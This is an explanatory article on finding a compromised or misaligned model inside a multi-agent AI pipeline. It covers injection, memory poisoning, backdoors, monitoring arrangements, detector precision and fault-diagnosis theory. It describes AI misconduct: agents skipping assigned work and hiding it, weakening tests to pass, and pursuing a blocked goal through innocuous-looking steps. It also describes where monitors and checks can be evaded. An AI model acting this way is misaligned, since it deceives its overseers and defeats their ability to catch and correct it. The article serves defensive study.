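# Detecting a single compromised or misaligned model within a multi-model pipeline

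## What is a multi-model pipeline, and how can one model in it go bad?

A multi-model pipeline is a system in which two or more AI models pass messages, files or decisions to one another to complete a task. Most of these models are large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge quantities of text and can operate software tools such as a web browser or a command line. Splitting a job among several models lets each keep to a narrow role and lets some check the others' work. But because each model builds on what the others produce, one model that serves the wrong aim can spoil the result even if the others do their work well.

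Each model instance in a pipeline is a member with its own role, permissions and context (the text it can draw on while it works). A checker is a member, or a model outside the pipeline, assigned to judge the work or conduct of others. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, treats participants as separate when others can address them individually and their outputs can affect one another. Several members may therefore run on the same underlying model.

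Suppose an online shop uses a pipeline of five members to change its website. The planner turns an engineer's request into a list of subtasks. The coder writes the code, the tester writes and runs tests on it, and the reviewer reads the result and approves it or sends it back. The deployer, the only member with credentials for the live servers, releases the approved version. People have built or proposed similar designs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a software team of architect, coder, tester and reviewer. *AgentMesh* (2025) describes a prototype with a planner, a coder, a debugger and a reviewer, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4 with different instructions. The prototype's members communicate mostly through plans and code files that they leave for the next member, so a record of their chat would omit much of what they exchange.

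Other pipelines are less sequential. In the agent teams of Claude Code, a coding tool from the AI developer Anthropic, a lead agent assigns tasks and its teammates also message one another directly. In Anthropic's *Code Review* service, several agents examine the same code change in parallel, each looking for a different kind of fault, and a verification step then checks their findings against how the code actually behaves.

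### How the coder could go bad

A compromised model serves an outsider, while a misaligned model pursues a goal that its developers and operators did not intend, without an outsider's involvement. The shop's coder can become compromised or misaligned in more than one way, and the evidence available to a checker depends on how it happened.

The best-known way for a model to go bad is by following injected instructions. The coder opens a web page to look up a programming library, and the page contains an attacker's text, which the coder follows as if it were part of its orders. A checker can look for the planted text among the coder's inputs and for a change in the coder's behavior after reading it. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, point out that a hijacked agent has to act through its tools, which makes the record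 of its tool calls a natural place to search. Because the change can come in the middle of a run, the checker in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reviews a subordinate agent's full action history before that agent's results return to the agent that delegated the work.

Many agents keep notes from one session to the next, so poisoned memory can affect a model long after the false note was written. A false note that enters the coder's memory in March could steer it in May, during a run whose other inputs are all clean. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes such a case, with no detectable anomaly either when the bad entry is written or when it takes effect. A checker with access only to the May run could at best notice odd behavior. To find the source, it needs a record of which session wrote each note and from what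 material.

Someone may also have altered the coder's weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes controlled research in which models learned a dormant trigger, behaved normally on benchmarks and kept the trigger through common safety training. Good test results are therefore weak evidence that the weights are clean. A cryptographic fingerprint of the weight file reveals any change made after it was taken, but not earlier ones. According to the same paper, an unmodified model can also acquire a similar dormant policy through its memory, its start-up configuration or the descriptions of its tools. Two coders could therefore misbehave in the same way even though only one fails the fingerprint check.

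With a swapped model, the approved weights are intact, but the coder's requests go to some other model, perhaps a cheaper one or an attacker's. If the shop hosts its own models, it can compare the fingerprint of the running weights with that of the approved ones. If an outside provider hosts them, the shop can only ask the coder fixed questions and compare the answers with earlier ones, and a routine update by the provider would change those answers too.

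A goal acquired in training leaves the least evidence. There is no planted text to find, and the weight file matches its fingerprint because the developer released the model with that goal. A checker can examine only the coder's actions, any reasoning it writes down, and its internal numerical state if the operator can read it. In March 2026, Anthropic listed a misaligned model among the reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. It said that it did not see this in practice, though it tests every model it releases for misalignment. If that is right, people building detectors for this case have few natural examples to learn from.

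Finally, a member can pick up a goal from its context. For example, if the planner keeps stressing that the release must go out today, the coder may come to treat passing the tests as its whole aim and start weakening them. The message traffic, the record of who sent what to whom and when, would show the pressure building. Yang and colleagues find that direct evidence is more limited for this kind of drift than for the spread of malicious content. Studies of persuasion show that other members can redirect a model's later behaviour, but it is less clear when the change lasts. They also argue that drift should count as a security failure only if there is a stated objective with a boundary around it. This matters in practice too, because a checker can't measure the coder's drift without a written account of what the coder is for.

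When all five members run on the same model, as in *AgentMesh*, altered weights or a goal learned in training will be present in all of them, including the reviewer. Injected text or a poisoned note may affect only the coder. "One bad member" can therefore mean one bad context or one bad model, and it is safe to assume the other four are sound only when the problem is a bad context.

Bad conduct can also be as undramatic as skipping work. *Kaer* (2026) reports tests of teams with one malicious agent each. In all but one of the scenarios, that agent tried to push the team's plan beyond the task. In the other, it skipped its assigned work and hid that it had done so. The shop's equivalent is a tester that reports success without running any tests, and the clue would be the missing test runs in the log.

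### Bad surroundings and honest mistakes

Not everything that goes wrong in a pipeline comes from a bad member. Yang and colleagues distinguish four positions from which an adversary can start:

| Where the adversary starts | What it controls | In the shop's pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the system | Content or services that members use | The author of the web page that the coder reads |
| At the user's seat | An authorised way of giving instructions | An employee who asks for code that copies customer data |
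| Inside, as a member | One or more participating models | Whoever controls the coder |
| In the infrastructure | Shared parts such as the coordinator, router, state store or monitoring service | Whoever can rewrite messages or logs |

The table shows where the influence begins, which may not be where the damage appears. An outsider's web page can turn the coder into a compromised member. A malicious employee can cause harm without a bad member, because the five models may carry out the request as given, and replacing one of them would change nothing. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) also lists compromised tools separately from malicious agents. If the shop's testing software falsely returns "all passed", the tester that repeats this is accurately reporting the result it received.

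A bad member is hardest to identify when the infrastructure is corrupted, because the evidence against members comes from shared components. A corrupted router could change the coder's file on its way to the reviewer, and the log would then show the coder sending malicious code it didn't write. A corrupted log store could delete the entry showing that the coder's original file was harmless.

Honest members, meaning those that still pursue their assigned task, can also make mistakes. Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its agents deleted branches of shared code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted changes to a live database. The company attributes all of these to overeagerness, with the model trying to help and going further than the user wanted. An attacker might have done the same things, so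 it is seldom possible to tell from a single incident whether the member was honest. A misaligned member might well prefer sabotage that looks like a mistake.

Some honest members repeat what a bad one told them. Suppose the coder writes, falsely, that the head of engineering has waived a security check. The reviewer includes the claim in its summary, and the deployer releases the code. Only the coder was bad, though the reviewer repeated the false claim and the deployer performed the harmful act. Yang and colleagues describe attacks in which outside content passes through trusted members this way, with each step looking valid on its own, until it reaches a member that can act on it. They recommend testing a suspected chain with controlled replay. In this example, an investigator would run the reviewer again without the false claim. If it now objects to the missing check, the fault lay in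 what it had received.

### How to measure a detector, and why rare cases are hard

Most detectors give each run or action a suspicion score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both recall, which is the share of bad cases that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of good cases that it flags.

AUROC summarises the detector across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. None of these measures depends on the base rate, which is how common bad cases are among all the cases examined. What an operator usually wants to know does depend on it: when the alarm goes off, how likely is it to be real? That quantity is called precision. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*,

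precision = (*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

Say the shop's pipeline completes 100,000 runs, and a member is bad in 1 of every 1,000. That makes 100 bad runs and 99,900 good ones. A detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate catches 95 of the bad runs, which sounds excellent. It also flags 999 good ones. Of 1,094 alarms, about 9% are real. The same detector looks very different at other base rates:

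| Bad runs | True alarms per 100,000 runs | False alarms per 100,000 runs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47,500 | 500 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,500 | 900 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 10 | about 1,000 | 1% |

Better recall barely improves precision, the share of alarms that are real. Even if the detector caught all 100 bad runs at the 1-in-1,000 rate, only 9% of its alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to just under 0.1%. Overlooking this effect is called the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can predict misconduct before it happens, accounts for the effect by assuming that 8% of cases are bad. Even at that fairly generous rate, no model it tested caught at least three-quarters of the bad cases while keeping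 its precision at 70% or more.

Published tests tend to fall in the top rows of the table. In eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision of 0.97 to 0.99 on a test set in which 144 of 165 runs had failed. It also calculates that, at a threshold giving 63% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, precision would be 0.25 if 5% of runs failed and 0.06 if 1% did.

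A detector can have a fairly high AUROC and still produce mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained on records of single agents had an AUROC of 0.879, yet at a 2% attack rate it produced about twelve false alerts for every true one, and at a rate of 1 in 1,000 its precision was 0.004. Precision also depended on the mix of harmless runs. At the 2% rate, it was 0.117 when all the harmless runs were ordinary and 0.039 when all of them were chosen to be hard to tell from attacks. A pipeline whose honest models often make mistakes will presumably produce many such hard cases. Detectors that the team trained on one benchmark also did no better than chance on another.

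Error rates measured on a system in use are somewhat better. Anthropic measured a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions by its employees' coding agents. The checker missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, though with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. If 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous, about 17% of alarms would be real at those rates. But these rates are per action. If errors are independent, a run of 100 checked actions, all harmless, has roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm.

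Human checkers also become less reliable when problems are rare. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine approval requests. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, compared with 89% for the automated checker. Those who had already answered 50 or more requests stopped it only about 5% of the time.

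### From noticing to repairing

Even a correct alarm shows only that something is wrong. Identifying the member responsible, which is called attribution, is a separate task, and so are stopping that member and repairing the damage. The shop might notice customer data leaving its servers without knowing whether the coder, the reviewer or the router caused it.

The shop can act before it knows which member is bad, either by halting all five or by blocking a dangerous action without asking why a member attempted it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) takes the second approach and deliberately assumes nothing about whether an agent misunderstood its task or followed an injected instruction. Anthropic also blocks the action whatever the cause and lets the agent look for a safer route, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. Low precision is tolerable when an alarm only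 blocks an action, but it would not be if the shop removed the coder at every alarm, because in the worked example it would be wrong more than nine times in ten.

Repair does depend on the cause. Restarting the coder with clean inputs fixes it if it followed injected text or picked up a goal during the run. A restart doesn't help if the coder reloads a poisoned memory, or if its goal came from training, in which case the shop needs a different model. Yang and colleagues also stress that removing the source of a compromise leaves behind whatever other members have copied into their memories, files and credentials. Even if the shop shuts the coder down within a minute, its code may still be running on the live servers, and the reviewer's memory may still hold a note that the waived security check is no longer required.

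## How are models arranged to check one another?

In the shop's pipeline, the tester and the reviewer both check the coder's work, but nothing checks the planner, the deployer or the reviewer. The shop could arrange its checks differently. Where it puts them matters as much as how good each checker is, because a checker's position determines what evidence it receives and whether it receives it in time to prevent harm.

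### Approving each step

The simplest arrangement is a gate, a checker that must approve every action before it takes effect. When the coder asks to run a command, the gate reads the command along with the task and perhaps some recent history, then allows or blocks it. The automated checker in Claude Code works roughly this way. A gate can stop harm instead of reporting it afterwards, but the coder has to wait for each verdict. If each verdict takes two seconds, 100 actions add more than three minutes to a run.

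A gate can also screen messages between members. Yang and colleagues describe SAIGuard, a defence that predicts how a message would change the system's state and intercepts harmful messages before delivery. In the shop, a gate like this might stop the coder's false claim about a waived security check before the reviewer read it.

No gate can block something that a member fails to do, such as the tests that a bad tester skips.

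Harm spread over many steps is also hard to detect. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work for long periods. After a safeguard blocked the model, it pursued the same goal through steps that could each look acceptable. OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session until the user has looked at it. OpenAI then re-created a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. Because OpenAI already knew about these situations, the test is weak evidence that the safeguards would catch new kinds of misconduct.

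### Showing the checker only the proposed action

A gate that reads the same web page as the coder can be misled by the same planted text, so one remedy is to show the gate less. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google did this for the AI agent in its browser. A planning model reads web pages and proposes the next action, such as clicking a button. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, receives only metadata about that action, without raw text from the page, and decides whether the action serves the user's goal. If the critic rejects it, the planner gets feedback and tries another plan. After repeated failures, the planner can hand control back to the user. Google Cloud describes the same critic in Chrome's auto browse feature.

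The critic has less context than the planner but, as Parker points out, a simpler job. Chrome also has other components that limit which sites the agent can use, check each page for injected instructions, and ask the user to confirm steps such as payments. Parker gives no recall or false-alarm rate for the critic, so it's hard to tell how much of the protection comes from it.

Suppose the shop put a similar critic in front of the coder. If the engineer asked for a new button color and the coder tries to edit the payment code, the metadata alone is suspicious. But if the engineer asked for a change to the payment code, an honest edit and a hidden back door could have identical metadata. The critic also wouldn't help against a malicious employee, because it judges everything else against the employee's request.

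### Reading the whole run

A central checker reads everything the members send, write and do. It can compare the tester's report that all tests passed with a log that contains no test runs, or trace a false claim from the coder through the reviewer to the deployer. Of all the arrangements, this one is the most likely to detect problems that no single step reveals.

OpenAI uses central checkers on its own agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, an earlier version ran for five months and checked tens of millions of internal coding sessions after the fact. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate internal attack exercises, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. That is encouraging, but it is a weak test because employees can report only what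 they notice.

OpenAI now monitors its models in stages because reading everything closely takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which small classifiers read a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They escalate possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the tool actions, the available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much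 computing power as the model use it monitors. By October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed four automated layers, followed by a human response.

When bad runs are rare, checking in stages makes a larger share of alarms real. Suppose the first stage has 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. The second stage catches 90% of the bad runs it receives and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. Together they have 72% recall (0.8 × 0.9) and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% (0.05 × 0.02). If 1 run in 1,000 is bad, about 42% of the final alarms are real, compared with less than 2% for the first stage alone. However, a bad run that the first stage clears never reaches the second.

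A more basic problem is that a compromised coder could copy the shop's customer data in well under half an hour, so an alarm after half an hour would help mainly with the cleanup.

Without cheap first stages, checking can be very expensive. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) recounts how METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, some millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments. METR used AI to go through them and spent roughly $400,000 on model access. Its investigators still had doubts about whether the AI readers were describing the agents accurately.

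The same doubt applies to everyday monitoring. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write that monitors are now the main oversight of agents inside AI companies, and that developers often build them from their own internal models. They propose that outside evaluators test separately whether monitors cover every use, whether they would detect a rogue agent, and whether they can be trusted. A shop whose central checker ran on the same model as its five members might pass the first test and fail the third, because the checker would share any goal the model had learned in training.

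### Letting members check one another

In peer review, members judge each other's work before using it or passing it on. The shop's reviewer already does this for the coder. Unlike a metadata critic, it can read the code, and each review adds one more reading plus any rework. But if the reviewer is the bad member, its approval is worthless. The deployer also acts after the last review, so peer review doesn't cover its actions.

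Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a larger-scale trial of peer review. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, asking them to find security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and then a separate arbiter agent decided whether each submission was valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to chosen parts of the same code.

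With Claude Mythos Preview, the 45 agents found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per vulnerability within the core code, where the independent agents had to look. The group found about three times as many vulnerabilities per token overall, but roughly half of its finds were outside the core code. The two methods had only 12 vulnerabilities in common, so each found many that the other missed.

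The experiment shows that peer review can work as part of a large and productive group. It's much weaker evidence that peer review can catch a bad member, because Anthropic didn't plant one, and its account doesn't include the number of false reports that the peers or the arbiter rejected. An agent that overlooked a bug also didn't spoil anyone else's work, whereas if the shop's planner leaves a security requirement out of its list, every later member works from the wrong instructions.

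In another experiment, Anthropic did include a lying agent. A listening agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a situation it couldn't observe. It relied on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, but nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable. As that rate increased, Claude Mythos 5 kept making about 85% of its routing decisions correctly, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

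The liar could be detected only because other members had some of the same information. In the shop, only the coder reads the web page about the programming library, so no other member can contradict its account of the page. If the reviewer also opened the page, it could check that account, but it might be exposed to the same planted text.

### Voting and debate

The shop could also have three coders do the same task and accept the version most of them support. Three coders cost three times as much as one, and the shop has to wait for the slowest. Voting is easiest when answers are short, but two honest coders may write different programs, so the shop would have to compare how the programs behave on tests.

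A vote helps when one copy of a model misbehaves for a reason the others don't share, such as a poisoned note in its own memory. There are strict mathematical limits on how many bad voters a group can tolerate. Yang and colleagues warn that agreement can look like stronger evidence than it is when voters share models, context or sources. For example, three coding models with the same altered weights may all insert the same back door. Even if the coding models are honest, they will all follow a bad planner.

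The majority can also override a correct warning. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as job candidates. The facts known to all four favored the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favored the right one. After discussion, most of the group voted for the right option in about 85% of cases when the agents ran on Mythos 5, but in only 17% to 36% with the other models tested. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. If only the tester has seen the coder do something odd, a vote might be the wrong way to use that knowledge.

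Debate is another way to use disagreement. One model argues that the coder's change is unsafe, the coder defends it, and a judge (a model or a person) decides. The judge only has to recognize a flaw when the critic points to it, which should be easier than finding one in a long and complicated program. But several rounds of argument take time, and the judge sees mainly what the two sides choose to present, so it may never learn of a back door that the critic misses. Persuasiveness is also a risk. Yang and colleagues cite research in which one member steered otherwise sound participants, and other work in which individually true statements led a group to a false belief.

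The table compares the six arrangements as the shop might use them.

| Arrangement | What the checker sees | When it can step in | What it must trust | Main cost | Bad member it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate on each step | One action, the task, some history | Before the action | That every action goes through the gate | A wait at every step | A tester that skips its tests |
| Proposed action or metadata only | The action's description and the user's goal | Before the action | The description and the goal | A short check at every step | A coder that hides a back door in an expected file |
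| Central checker | All logged messages, files and actions | During the run or afterwards | The logs and the checker's own model | Computing, and people to handle alarms | A coder that finishes its harm before the alarm |
| Peer review | The work a member hands over | Before the next member uses it | The reviewer | An extra reading, plus rework | The reviewer itself |
| Voting | Several answers to the same task | Before anyone uses the result | That most voters are sound and don't share a fault | Every extra copy | A planner that misleads all the voters |
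| Debate | The arguments and evidence each side offers | Before the judge's decision | The judge, and a critic able to find the flaw | Several rounds of argument | A coder whose flaw the critic overlooks |

### Five questions for any defence

Yang and colleagues propose a "defense contract" for comparing defences on five points: the path target (the failure to prevent and the route to it), observation, intervention, the trust boundary and recovery. These points are most useful when applied to a specific case. One example would be the coder's false claim that the head of engineering had waived a security check, if a web page had hijacked the coder.

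| Question | Metadata critic in front of the deployer | Central checker |
|---|---|---|
| Path target: what does it interrupt? | The release, which is the last step | The false claim's movement between members |
| Observation: what can it see? | The proposed release and the engineer's request, but not the code | Every logged message, file and action |
| Intervention: what can it change, and when? | It can block the release beforehand | It can pause the run, possibly after the release |
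| Trust boundary: what must stay sound? | The critic, the metadata and the request | The checker, the router and the log store |
| Recovery: what can it repair? | Nothing; the false claim stays in the reviewer's notes | Nothing directly, but its records show where the claim went |

The critic has the advantage in timing, but it would probably approve the release because the engineer asked for one and the metadata doesn't mention that a security check is missing. Even if the critic blocked the release, the hijacked coder might be able to send data out through its own tools. Yang and colleagues make the general point that blocking one step doesn't protect a system while another route to the same harm stays open.

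The central checker has the evidence it needs, since the log contains no message from the head of engineering, but it must read the log quickly enough to act in time. Neither arrangement cleans the reviewer's notes. That cleaning is part of recovery, which Yang and colleagues found researchers have tested less directly than prevention and containment.

### Detail, breadth and the single point of failure

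A local checker monitors one member or one connection, while a global checker monitors the whole pipeline. Yang and colleagues observe that a local checker may have a detailed history of its neighbors, whereas a global one may cover more of the system through coarser logs. A local checker assigned to the coder could read every draft and detect that the coder deleted a difficult test and restored it just before review, but it couldn't trace the reviewer's note about a waived check back to the coder. A global checker could trace the note, but it would miss the deleted test if its log recorded only finished files.

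The shop could give the global checker all the detail as well, but this would take more computing. One component would then hold customer data, credentials and every member's messages, and perhaps the power to stop all the members. An attacker who took it over could read all of that data and hide any activity in the pipeline. Even an ordinary crash of that component would leave the whole pipeline unwatched.

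OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for stopping research jobs that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains the mechanism in *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026). A monitor sends Control Room the ID of the job to stop. The next time that job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks the job's permission and rejects the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from cached permissions, and OpenAI is trying to shorten it. If Control Room fails, or if someone shuts it down or tampers with it, the software rejects all covered requests until the service is back.

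Engineers call this failing closed. When the checker breaks, the pipeline stops instead of running unsupervised, which is probably the right choice for a laboratory training its most capable models. A shop might hesitate, since anyone able to crash its checker could then stop its website updates. Failing closed also doesn't help when a checker keeps running but gives wrong answers. If an attacker has altered the central checker to approve the coder's back door, the shop needs a second checker that doesn't depend on the first.

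Companies have published much less about how often these arrangements fail than about how they work. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes many monitoring techniques as new and says their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

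## When can mutual checking identify the faulty model?

Computer engineers faced a version of this problem in the 1960s, when they wanted large machines to find their own faulty parts but any part that ran a test might also be faulty. Preparata, Metze and Chien worked out when such a machine can still identify the faulty parts in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (1966). Their report became a journal paper in 1967, and engineers call its approach the PMC model, after the authors' initials.

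### Units that test one another

In the PMC model, a machine consists of units, some of which test others. Each test gives a verdict of 1 for "faulty" or 0 for "sound". A sound unit always gives the right verdict, while a faulty unit may give either verdict, whatever the condition of the unit it tests. An outside observer collects the verdicts and knows which units tested which, but not which units are faulty. The observer assumes that at most *t* units are faulty. In a pipeline, the reviewer's reading of the coder's work is a test, and "faulty" covers both compromised and misaligned models.

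To identify every faulty unit from one round of tests, a machine with up to *t* faulty units needs at least 2*t* + 1 units in total, and at least *t* other units must test each one.

If two of four members may be bad, mutual checking may not identify them. Suppose the planner and the coder clear each other and accuse the tester and the reviewer, who clear each other and accuse the planner and the coder. Either pair could be the bad one, and the verdicts don't show which. With five members and at most two bad, at least three are sound. If three members clear one another in a loop, they are either all sound or all bad, because a sound member would have accused a bad one. Since at most two can be bad, all three are sound, and the observer can rely on their verdicts about everyone else.

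The number of testers matters because a tester may itself be bad. If two members may be bad and only the reviewer tests the deployer, a bad reviewer leaves the observer unable to tell whether the deployer is also bad.

These two conditions are enough if no two units test each other, a result that Lee and Shin, in *Probabilistic Diagnosis of Multiprocessor Systems* (1994), credit to Hakimi and Amin. The size requirement then follows from the other condition. If *t* others test each of *n* units, there are at least *nt* tests. With at most one test per pair, there are at most *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tests, so *n* must be at least 2*t* + 1.

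When two models test each other, the results may not identify the faulty one, even if every model is tested by at least one other. Suppose a pipeline has a coder, a reviewer and a tester, and one of them is faulty. The coder and the reviewer test each other, and the coder also tests the tester. If the coder and the reviewer accuse each other and the coder clears the tester, either the coder or the reviewer could be faulty.

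The shop's pipeline falls well short. Three of its members are unchecked, so it isn't guaranteed to identify even one bad member. Ten tests would be enough to identify any two if the five members were arranged in a circle and each tested the next two. Preparata and colleagues proved that this design works for any *t*, with 2*t* + 1 units each testing the next *t*. Their proof assumes that every tester is competent, but a deployer built only to release code might not be able to judge a plan.

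### A ring of three

The smallest useful case has three members and at most one fault. Member 1 tests 2, 2 tests 3, and 3 tests 1.

| Faulty member | 1's verdict on 2 | 2's verdict on 3 | 3's verdict on 1 | Possible patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0,0,0 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 | 0,0,1 or 1,0,1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 1,0,0 or 1,1,0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0,1,0 or 0,1,1 |

If member 1 is faulty, for example, member 2 correctly clears member 3, and member 3 correctly accuses member 1. Only member 1's verdict is unpredictable. No pattern appears in two rows, so the observer can always tell which member is faulty. The only pattern missing from the table is 1,1,1, which can't occur unless at least one assumption is false.

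Most failures give no such warning. Suppose members 1 and 2 are both faulty. Member 3 still accuses 1, but the other two verdicts can be anything. If 1 clears 2 and 2 accuses 3, the pattern is 0,1,1, and the table points to member 3. The operator then removes the only honest member and keeps the two faulty ones. This would happen a quarter of the time if the faulty members' verdicts were coin flips, and two faulty members that cooperated could make it happen every time.

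One imperfect test can also lead the operator to remove an honest member. Suppose only member 1 is faulty. Member 1 falsely accuses member 2, member 2 correctly clears member 3, and member 3 misses the fault and clears member 1. The pattern is 1,0,0, so the operator removes member 2. Anthropic's checker for coding agents missed 17% of a small sample of real overeager actions. If member 3 missed faults at that rate and member 1 always accused member 2, the operator would remove an honest member about one time in six.

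False alarms are a bigger problem when bad members are rare. With a 1% false-alarm rate per test, about 3% of entirely clean runs would contain at least one false alarm, and in nearly all of those runs the ring would flag a member as bad. In 100,000 runs of which 100 had a bad member, the ring would flag almost 3,000 good members and at most 100 bad ones.

### Fewer tests, or no trusted observer

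An operator who replaces bad members in stages needs fewer tests than one who identifies them all at once. Suppose five members form a ring, each testing only the next, and up to two may be bad. If the only accusation comes from 5 and is against 1, then 1 must be bad. If the accusation were false, 5 would be bad, and so would 4, which cleared 5, and 3, which cleared 4. That would exceed the limit of two. Member 2 might also be bad, since only 1 tests it. The operator can replace 1 and run the tests again. Preparata and colleagues showed that this ring always reveals at least one bad member when there are one or two, so each round needs only five tests, compared with ten to identify all the bad members at once. For 14 units with up to six faults, they give a staged design with 24 tests, compared with 84 to identify all the faults at once. In a pipeline, each test may be a lengthy model call,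 so running fewer tests saves time, but any other bad member keeps working until a later round.

All this depends on a sound observer that sees every verdict. Thulasiraman and Su, in *Diagnosis in a Network of Processors*, describe this as the usual assumption and also a bottleneck. Alternatively, each unit can reach its own conclusions, accepting a neighbor's reports only after testing that neighbor and finding it sound. The shop's reviewer would then accept the tester's verdict on the coder only after checking the tester. This approach needs *t* + 1 testers for each member instead of *t*.

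### Agreeing without naming the liar

Sometimes a pipeline only needs its sound members to make the same decision, and identifying the faulty one can wait. This problem is called Byzantine agreement. A Byzantine member can do anything, including sending different messages to different recipients. *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* (2022) observes that faults in the PMC model are also Byzantine.

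The classic treatment is *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which a commander sends an order to lieutenants, and the commander or some of the lieutenants may be traitors. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow the one he sent. Suppose a planner model sends a reviewer and a deployer the order "release" or "hold". The deployer receives "release", but the reviewer reports that it received "hold". Either the planner sent two different orders or the reviewer's report is false, and the deployer can't tell which. The deployer has to follow the planner's order, because the planner may be sound. But if the reviewer really did receive "hold" and follows the same rule, a faulty planner has caused two sound models to follow different orders.

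Adding a fourth member solves the problem. The planner sends its order to the deployer, the reviewer and the tester. Each of them forwards the value it received to the other two, then follows the majority of its three values. If the planner is sound and orders "release" but the reviewer falsely reports "hold", the deployer has two values of "release" and one of "hold", so it releases. If the planner is bad and sends "hold" to the reviewer but "release" to the other two, all three sound members have the same three values and choose "release". The deployer acts correctly in both cases, but it receives the same values from the same members each time, so it cannot determine whether the planner or the reviewer is bad.

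In general, tolerating *t* bad members this way takes at least 3*t* + 1 members in total. The number of messages also grows quickly. A single order takes 9 messages among four members with one bad member, and 156 among seven with two.

Identifying one faulty member takes three members in the PMC model, while reaching Byzantine agreement despite one faulty member takes four. The PMC model needs fewer because it assumes that sound testers never make mistakes and that an observer receives every verdict. Byzantine agreement assumes neither, though it does assume that messages arrive intact and that each recipient knows who sent them.

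Signatures change how many faulty members a group can tolerate. If every member signs its messages and nobody can forge a signature, the reviewer can't invent an order from the planner. If the planner signs both "release" and "hold", the two messages prove its misconduct, so in this case reaching agreement also identifies the liar. Lamport and colleagues show that with unforgeable messages the loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are. Lamport's note on an earlier paper, *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* by Pease, Shostak and Lamport, gives 2*t* + 1 members as enough to tolerate *t* faulty ones when messages are signed. The figures probably differ because agreeing on what one member ordered is easier than combining everyone's opinions. If the group decides by majority vote, bad members must remain a minority even if everyone signs.

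A signature proves who sent a message but not whether the message is true. Signatures would help with the coder's false claim that the head of engineering waived a security check, because the head's signature would be missing. A hijacked coder can still sign its own work, though, so they would not help with a back door in its code.

### What language models change

Language models break several of the assumptions behind these results.

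Sound models can misjudge answers, which violates the most obvious assumption behind mutual checking, that a sound tester is always right. In an example from Jo and Park's *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025), eight honest evaluator models scored ten answers to one question. One correct answer got 100 out of 100 from one evaluator and 19 from another. After the system combined the scores, a wrong answer ranked above that correct one. These were fairly capable models judging a multiple-choice question, which should be easier than finding a hidden fault in a program.

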